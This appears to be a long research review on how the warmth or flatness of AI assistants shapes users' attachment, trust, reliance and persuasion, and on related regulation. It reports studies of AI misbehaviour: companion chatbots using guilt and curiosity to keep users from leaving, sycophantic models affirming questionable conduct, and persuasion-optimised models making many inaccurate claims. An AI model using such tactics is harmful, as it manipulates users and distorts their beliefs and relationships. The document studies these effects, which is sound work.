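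The question was about feelings toward the AI, so a bad answer might mean anything from irritation to real hurt. If each group was about the same size and said goodbye at about the average rate, the 15.8% is roughly 25 people. But goodbye rates were also higher at the cold end of the scale, which is surprising for a system designed to avoid relationships. Some people apparently became attached to it anyway and then found its curt farewell unpleasant. Making an existing assistant colder would affect many people who already had a relationship with the warmer version, and the trial did not include this situation.

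### Messages that keep people from leaving

The trial tested warmth as a general style. Some companion apps use emotional language more narrowly, to stop people from ending a conversation. *The Prompt*, a webinar series from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, featured research on this by Julian De Freitas in August 2026. De Freitas and his collaborators had a language model play the user on six companion apps. In 200 conversations with each app, the model chatted briefly and said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

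On five of the apps, 37% of the answers used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental health, never used any of these tactics, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

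The researchers then tested the tactics in one experiment with 1,161 US adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They were free to leave at that point. After the control reply, which wished them a calm and peaceful day, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 messages. They sent 1.6 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

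Curiosity and anger seemed to explain why users kept writing. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing", while angry people tended to send a few quick messages of protest. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured the emotions with a questionnaire after the chat. Guilt might also matter more to someone who has used a companion for a year than to someone who started 15 minutes ago.

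These results are evidence against the idea that emotional expression is what makes an assistant manipulative. The control reply was kind, and almost everybody who received it left. The most effective reply has hardly any emotion, and an entirely unemotional version, such as "There is one further item to review before you close this session", would probably arouse much the same curiosity. Removing emotional expression would eliminate the pleading and the guilt trips but leave the most effective tactic.

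In another experiment, people who read the needy and coercive replies were more likely to say that they would stop using the app and tell others about it. The "one more thing" reply did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. De Freitas reports that noticing the manipulative intent makes people less likely to continue the conversation out of curiosity. Editing out the most obvious signs of manipulation could therefore remove a cue that helps users resist it.

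### A colder voice

In voice conversations, an assistant can also express emotion through how it speaks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The team, which included researchers from MIT and OpenAI, measured outcomes including loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

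The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. Heavy use could be bad for people, but lonely people may also have more reason to talk to a chatbot, and comparing heavy and light users can't separate these explanations.

The lack of an effect on loneliness agrees with the steering trial, which also found no change in social health, but the lack of an effect on dependence seems to conflict with it. Sample size may explain the difference, since Fang and colleagues had about 330 people for each version, while Kirk and colleagues had about 800 on each side of their main comparison. An engaging voice may also be a weaker treatment than the steering vector, because it can deliver much the same words as a neutral voice, whereas the steering vector changed what the model said about itself and about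 the user. If so, a company that gives its assistant a flatter voice but leaves its wording alone should not expect much change in attachment.

### Separating tone from agreement

Because the warm models in the steering trial were also more sycophantic, some of the attachment may have come from agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested agreement separately in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a three-week study that recruited 1,364 US adults. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. All versions had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

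The topics all involved questionable behavior, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so affirming it could do harm. Compared with the neutral version, the affirming one made people feel better after a conversation and more inclined to act on its advice. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the affirming version weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It also left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

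Feeling understood seems to have been the main reason people shifted toward asking the AI for advice. People felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral version than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.13 points less for the affirming version. Statistically, feeling understood by the AI accounted for more than half of the shift, and feeling more certain accounted for none of it.

Warmth had similar effects in the steering trial, where the largest change in attachment was also in feeling understood. An assistant can evidently make users feel understood by agreeing with them, even without being instructed to sound warmer. If a developer removed the sympathy but left the agreement, some of the attachment would probably remain.

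But the study did not fully separate tone from agreement. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm users by default, the researchers had the model write an answer and then used a second pass to delete any validating or affirming language. That pass could easily delete sympathy ("That sounds exhausting") along with agreement ("You were right to leave"). In an earlier experiment with 391 people, the affirming version scored about half a standard deviation higher than the neutral one for emotional support, so users did not find the two equally warm, whatever the instructions were.

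One difference between the trials suggests that tone has an effect of its own. Affirmation made people find the conversations more helpful, but the warm models in the steering trial seemed no more helpful than the cold ones. If the warm models had increased attachment mainly by agreeing with people, their helpfulness ratings should probably have risen too. Half of the participants in that trial were also debating policy with a model instructed to argue for one side, which made it less able to agree with them. This evidence is indirect because the two trials also differed in country, model and questions. To measure how much of the effect is due to tone, someone would have to vary tone and agreement independently, as Cheng and colleagues did for a single reply, and run the experiment for weeks.

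Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were no larger for people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI advice. The trial's results on agreement therefore do not support the assumption, which critics of warm assistants often make, that lonely people are most at risk. Developers also cannot count on users to avoid the affirming version. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55% chose to continue with the affirming one, most often because they felt it understood them best.

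### Rules on companion features

Lawmakers have mostly responded to attachment by regulating companion chatbots, and most of the rules concern disclosure and safety more than tone. California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, signed on October 13, 2025, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across conversations. It exempts some video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and talks with them about their problems could plausibly fall under the definition.

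The law requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not limit warmth, flattery or emotional farewells.

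China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, went further in draft measures on human-like AI services that it published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence, and it required them to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. In the steering trial, people became attached through conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, which would have been too short to trigger either the Chinese or the Californian reminder.

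New York's bill S9051B comes closest to a legal ban on emotional expression, though only for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it prohibits AI companions from producing outputs that imply a relationship with a minor, are "framed as the AI's personal opinions or emotional appeals", or engage in flattery or sycophancy. The bill covers sycophancy separately from emotion, which fits the evidence better than a rule on tone alone would. The attorney general could bring cases on behalf of harmed users, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. According to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, the state Senate passed the bill unanimously in June 2026 and the Assembly passed it a day later. It then went to the governor.

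Business groups opposed the bill. The Business Council of New York State's memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objects that the bill "imposes strict liability on non-deceptive conduct" and argues that the state should first see how its existing law on AI companions works. That law took effect in November 2025 and requires notifications and safeguards. The objection is accurate about tone, since a chatbot can flatter a teenager without saying anything false. Whether that makes the rule bad depends partly on how teenagers respond to warmth and flattery over time, but the long trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues recruited only adults.

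## Trust and the appearance of objectivity

A user may feel less close to an assistant with a flat tone but still follow its advice as often as before, because it seems like an impartial expert. This objection holds only if a flat tone makes an assistant seem more objective and seeming more objective makes it more influential. The size of the overall effect is the product of these two effects.

The product of two such effects is often small. Researchers compare effects on different scales by expressing them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose a flat tone raises perceived objectivity by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived objectivity raises influence by 0.3. Influence then rises by only 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 4,400 people with each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting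 that, far more than any of the experiments on tone had. Studying each step separately is easier, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that do so.

### Human-like cues and trust

A flat tone could also reduce trust in an assistant, which would offset a gain in perceived objectivity. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined the size of this effect in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Each of 115 participants, mostly of student age, had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling).

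Competence affected trust more than warmth or empathy did. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Cognitive empathy added about 0.5 points, and affective empathy had no significant effect. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. Toning down a gushing assistant should therefore reduce trust in it only slightly, but removing all of its warmth might reduce trust by half a point.

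These results suggest that developers could remove some kinds of emotional expression without losing users' trust. An assistant that stopped claiming to share users' feelings would seem less human, but people would probably trust it about as much, as long as it still showed that it understood their situation.

The experiment also gives little evidence that friendliness makes an adviser seem less competent. Participants rated the warm versions about 0.4 points more competent than the coldest ones. Only affective empathy showed the opposite pattern, with perceived competence about 0.25 points lower at maximal than at minimal empathy, but this difference was not statistically significant.

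Each participant encountered all nine combinations of the two traits, which makes the differences between them more noticeable and may exaggerate the ratings. Someone who uses one assistant every day can't make that comparison. The instructions for minimal competence probably also made the answers worse, so part of the large effect of competence may reflect the quality of the advice. The researchers also didn't test whether people acted on what the chatbot told them.

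*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. Each person saw only one version of the adviser. It had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, and either the name David or a code such as "bot#156". It wrote either in a friendly way with small talk or in distant, procedural language. Friendly writing made the adviser seem 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale, and the human photo added 0.20 points. The name made no difference.

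None of these cues significantly affected cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's ability and reliability, or affective trust, which comes from a sense that the adviser cares and means well. A machine-like style produced no significant gain in cognitive trust, although the researchers had noted that it might look more professional in finance.

People who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust, and it was weaker among people who said they knew a lot about investing. Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues affect trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem human. That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if some people simply rated everything about a chatbot generously.

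The lack of a direct effect doesn't rule out their explanation either. Friendly writing raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the 0.39 correlation between perceived human-likeness and cognitive trust were entirely causal, trust would rise by only 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39). With about 630 people for each writing style, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more.

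An assistant can also lose trust by behaving more objectively. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement and judge claims on their merits, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default.

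Participants nevertheless trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default and found it less respectful and less satisfying. The share of people who changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, although users of the accuracy-first version were more likely than default users to become less confident. Each version had only about 50 users, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in opinion change. The study also varied tone and content together, since an assistant that disagrees more often probably sounds colder too. The result is still discouraging for trust calibration, because the accuracy-first version deserved more trust than the default.

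### The belief that machines are neutral

The idea that people regard machines as impartial predates today's chatbots. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named it the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective or trustworthy than people. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, 160 people booking a flight through an online agent were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. Those who already believed strongly in the machine heuristic were especially willing to trust the machine.

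Logg, Minson and Moore reported a similar preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People in their experiments made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The standard measure of reliance in such tasks is:

**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Weight measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice, so someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

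The advice in those experiments was a number, and people may more readily believe a machine is neutral when it gives a number than when it gives personal advice. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. More importantly, Sundar, Logg and their colleagues varied whether people thought they were dealing with a machine, whereas ChatGPT users already know they are, however it writes. The machine heuristic would lead people to trust a flat assistant more only if its mechanical style brought the belief in neutral machines to mind more strongly than this knowledge already does.

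More recent studies suggest that an AI label often lowers trust. In their second experiment on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some of their 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply. On seven-point scales, participants rated the source labeled human 0.56 points higher for ability and 1.09 points higher for integrity than the one labeled AI. They also rated the supposed human's advice as better and were more willing to seek it again.

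Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that AI labels make content seem less accurate. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) briefly reviews evidence that people rate art and poetry lower when they carry an AI label, even though people can hardly tell who made them. It also describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. However, the news site The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible but misinformation more credible. If other researchers replicate this, it would be a reason to worry about the machine heuristic in the cases where it does most harm.

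It therefore seems doubtful that people generally prefer machines, but they can prefer a human adviser and still overestimate how neutral an AI is. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only repeated the participants' views. Someone who asks for an outside opinion and gets their own back may be worse off than someone who never asked, because they now think a neutral party has confirmed it.

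Some evidence suggests that agreement is more believable in a cold voice. In the earlier experiment that varied style, agreement did less to convince people of the adviser's integrity when the reply was warm. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found a similar pattern. When their chatbot was less friendly, adapting to users' opinions made it seem more authentic and raised trust, but when it was friendly, the same behavior lowered trust. Participants tended to see the agreement as confirmation of their opinions, not as manipulation. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), which summarizes the study, warns that this gives manipulators a way to make users trust a model beyond its abilities. A developer who removed a sycophantic assistant's friendliness but not its sycophancy might help them do this.

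### Stated confidence

How certain an assistant sounds is separate from how warm it sounds, but editing one can easily change the other. In the restaurant loan example, the warm reply included "I'd lend only what you could stand to lose", while the flat one read "Lend only an amount you can afford to lose." The advice is the same, but the first wording presents it as a personal view and the second as an instruction. A reader who gave the second more weight might be responding to its certainty rather than its lack of emotion.

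In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

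A strict rule against human-like language would remove "I'm not sure" or make it impersonal. The experiment doesn't show that the impersonal version works worse, since similar effects can produce one significant result and one non-significant result. But only the first-person hedge has been clearly shown to help, so replacing it without a test would be risky for a developer.

Length can also make an assistant seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording of the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

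Matching stated confidence to actual confidence directly improves trust calibration because it gives users information about when to rely on the assistant, which neither a warm nor a flat tone does. Experiments on tone should therefore use warm and flat replies with the same hedges and about the same length. Otherwise, a flat assistant could appear more persuasive just because removing its expressions of sympathy also removed its hedges.

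### Perceived objectivity and the effect of agreement

The best-known evidence that perceived objectivity increases influence comes from the same experiment in which Cheng and colleagues labeled replies as coming from either a person or an AI. All the replies used the neutral, machine-like style. Agreement again raised people's belief that they were in the right, by 1.55 points, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship, by 1.04 points. The label made no significant difference to either judgment, even though people trusted the supposed human more.

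The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement convinced them that they were right and the less willing they became to make amends. The interaction terms, which measure how much the effect of agreement changes with perceived objectivity, were 0.72 for belief in being right and −0.52 for willingness to make amends, both large compared with the effects of agreement itself.

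The objection to flat affect predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that perceived objectivity caused the extra influence. The researchers randomly assigned agreement and the label, not how objective the adviser seemed, and participants' reactions to the reply may have shaped that impression. If an assistant convinces a woman that she was right to miss her sister's wedding, she will probably also call the assistant fair. Her judgment about the wedding would then explain her rating of the assistant, instead of the other way around.

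Other differences between people could produce the same pattern. Someone who generally respects advice might both rate advisers as objective and follow their recommendations, while a careless reader might do neither. Cheng and colleagues controlled for several traits, including personality and attitudes to AI, but they could not control for traits they did not measure.

The flood-barrier experiment has the same weakness. People who thought its chatbot was honest and unbiased moved further from the experts, but they might have thought so because its arguments had persuaded them. *Personalized to Persuade* also found that participants who described themselves as more knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more, which is a reason not to treat trust and reliance as interchangeable.

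To test whether perceived objectivity has its own effect, researchers must vary it randomly while keeping the assistant the same. Warnings are the most practical way to do this.

### Warnings about political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation, under instructions to be persuasive without making up evidence.

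Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message about bias. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. The last group read the same message and facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. The facts and photos were genuine, but the researchers chose them to match each participant's politics, so Republicans learned of Altman's donations to Democrats and Democrats learned of his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration.

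Without a message, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger version. The stronger version therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

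This is the strongest evidence that an assistant's apparent neutrality contributes to its influence. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the difference must have come from what people believed about it. The general notice also cast doubt on ChatGPT's neutrality but had no effect, so people seem to need a specific reason to think an adviser is against them before they discount what it tells them.

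But a partisan warning may do more than lower perceived objectivity. People who saw the strong version wrote more and argued back more, and they showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the arguments without answering them. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that this looks like people defending their side against an opponent. If so, part of the 28% comes from political hostility, which switching between a warm and a flat tone would hardly affect.

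The warning also made ChatGPT seem less neutral, whereas a flat tone would supposedly make it seem more so. Most people in the group that saw no message did not consider ChatGPT strongly biased, so its perceived neutrality may have had less room to rise than to fall. Even the strongest warning left 72% of the persuasive effect, so much of that effect must have come from something other than apparent neutrality, most obviously the arguments.

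If the economists are right about these questions, the loss of influence was also bad, because people who distrusted ChatGPT kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

### Warnings about sycophancy

Warnings have been less effective against sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being. A third group saw only "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a fourth saw no banner.

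The plain AI label, which resembles the disclosure California requires of some companion chatbots, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings relative to no banner, in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| The AI's ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
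| The AI's objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who saw a warning thought somewhat less of the AI, but its agreement influenced them about as much as it influenced people who saw no warning. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings could give a false sense of protection. That conclusion seems reasonable for policy, since a regulator who measured only trust would think the warning had worked.

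The warnings may have had some effect on influence. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat a benefit as absent only if the confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The intervals for people's belief that they were right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two warnings, so that result is inconclusive by this standard. The evidence on repairing the relationship is clearer for the longer warning, which meets the standard for no benefit because its interval includes improvements of at most 0.09.

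The warnings barely changed perceived objectivity, so the experiment also does not show that it is unimportant. If each standard deviation of perceived objectivity raised influence by 0.3 standard deviations, a fall of 0.11 would lower influence by only 0.03. Detecting that would take about 14,000 people in each group, and this study had about 650. The partisan warnings probably worked better partly because they gave people a much stronger reason to be suspicious.

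People also felt just as understood, validated and cared for by the AI whether or not they had read a warning that it might flatter them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through this feeling, while a warning affects only what people conclude when they stop to evaluate the system. They cite research on human flattery in which compliments still influenced people who recognized them as insincere. They also suggest that people may have thought the warning applied to other users, or that knowing about the flaw may have made them overconfident that they could spot it.

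If AI assistants influence people mainly by making them feel understood, removing emotional expression might reduce that influence in a way that warnings cannot, because a flat reply makes people feel less understood. This is probably the best argument for changing the tone that the research on warnings provides. But agreement can also make people feel understood, and in the imagined disputes a neutral style did not reduce the effect of agreement on people's judgments.

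Some influence would survive a warning even in a perfectly rational person. Suppose that a man thinks there is a 50% chance that he was right in a quarrel. An honest adviser would side with him 80% of the time if he was right and 20% of the time if he was wrong, while a sycophantic one would always side with him. If he assumes that the adviser is honest, its agreement should raise his estimate from 50% to 80%. If a warning convinces him that there is an even chance it is sycophantic, he should expect agreement 90% of the time if he was right and 60% if he was wrong. His new estimate is:

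**0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%**

The warning removes two thirds of the influence in this invented case, but agreement still counts as weak evidence unless he is certain the adviser is a flatterer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model of whole conversations and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even an ideally rational user to become confident in a false belief. According to the trade publication PPC Land, neither warning the simulated users nor making the chatbot stick to facts solved the problem.

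Participants in the warning experiment discounted the AI's agreement much less than the man in the example did. They may have learned little from the banner because they already suspected that chatbots flatter users. Or they may have accepted the warning but failed to apply it to their own conversation.

### Influence without trust

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing who people thought had written a message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. The study showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage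 points, and 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

The AI label should have increased persuasion if the machine heuristic strongly affected policy opinions, and reduced it if distrust of AI did. Perhaps both effects exist and cancel out. A simpler explanation is that people reading an argument focus on the argument itself, because knowing what kind of author wrote it doesn't help them much in deciding whether it is correct.

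People's own sense of being persuaded is also unreliable. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, found differences in how far people's opinions moved that were not reflected in how persuasive they thought the AI was. If a company asked users whether its new, colder assistant was pushing them toward a view, they could say no and be wrong.

When only some items carry a credibility warning, people also find the unlabeled items more believable, according to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. If the law required warnings on companion apps but not on general-purpose assistants, users might take the missing warning as a sign that an assistant is impartial. Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbots.

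### The missing experiment on tone

The first step in the objection to flat affect, that removing emotion makes an assistant seem more objective, has less evidence than the second. Researchers have changed how neutral an assistant seems and measured its influence, but they have not run an experiment designed to test this first step. The flood-barrier study, which came closest, found no detectable effect of warmth on how honest and unbiased the chatbot seemed, but even its neutral chatbot was mildly warm.

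Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the replies in one experiment and, in the other, asked people how objective the adviser seemed. Asking the objectivity question in the style experiment would have tested the first step directly. The materials already exist, so the study would be cheap to run.

A positive result would still not show whether people were influenced because the assistant seemed more objective. To test that, researchers could give half of the participants in each tone group a believable, nonpartisan reason to doubt the assistant's neutrality, for example by saying that a company with an interest in the advice had paid for it. If a flat tone works by making the assistant seem objective, that doubt should reduce the flat assistant's influence more than the warm one's. Some replies would also need to contain bad advice, to show whether people follow a flat assistant as readily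 when it is wrong as when it is right.

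## Persuasion by facts and selected evidence

An assistant can also change people's minds by telling them things they didn't know, in any tone. For political opinions, this may be the main way AI persuades people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

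The models received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to tell stories, to point out that similar people agreed, to connect the position to the participant's moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the participant's views and listen before arguing (deep canvassing). The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing moved opinions less than the basic instruction.

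Deep canvassing is probably the closest of the eight strategies to what critics of warm assistants fear, because it begins by making people feel heard. Its poor result suggests that feeling heard adds little to a short political argument. But the researchers did not vary tone, and a model can supply facts in a friendly way. The experiment shows that facts persuade better than several psychological techniques, but not how well they would persuade in a completely flat tone.

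### Information density

The researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. They used GPT-4o to find 466,769 such claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of messages, GPT-4o's counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so information density could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the differences between strategies. The estimate is probably so imprecise because it is based on averages for eight strategies rather than on thousands of separate conversations. A broader analysis, which also used differences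 between models and training methods, attributed 44% of the variation in persuasiveness to information density.

Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims on its own. An instruction to use evidence also changes which arguments a model uses and how it presents them, so the claims may not account for all of the persuasive effect.

If they do deserve it, a developer could change an assistant's influence by accident while editing its tone. Suppose the developer removes two sentences of sympathy from every reply and the model fills the space with facts, adding ten claims to a typical conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add 3 points of influence, more than the gap between the best strategy and the basic one. An instruction to be brief as well as unemotional could have the opposite effect. In the sum over routes, the entry for facts is zero only if the edit doesn't change the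 facts the assistant gives.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, the automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. With open models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

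The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

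The false claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this is a fairly weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

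### Limiting how much the AI can write

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the role of information more directly by giving the AI less room to provide it. They compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, the strongest of whom were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

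The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 fewer than the AI.

The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

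Participants also rated their partners on 100-point scales. Under the limits, the AI's ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limits mainly affected information rather than warmth. That seems likely, but short messages also leave less room for empathy, and people did feel less understood, so some of the lost influence could have come from lost rapport.

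Seeming human did not help the AI persuade people. Under the limits, they found it 7.5 points more human-like, but it was less persuasive. A developer who made an assistant sound more mechanical but kept its long, factual answers would have little reason to expect it to influence political opinions less.

Later claims probably add less than early ones. Removing 25 claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, about half the figure from the 2025 study. With only a dozen claims, the AI still persuaded people as much as a coached elite debater did. The human persuaders' own accounts are also weak evidence that facts persuade more than rapport. They reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

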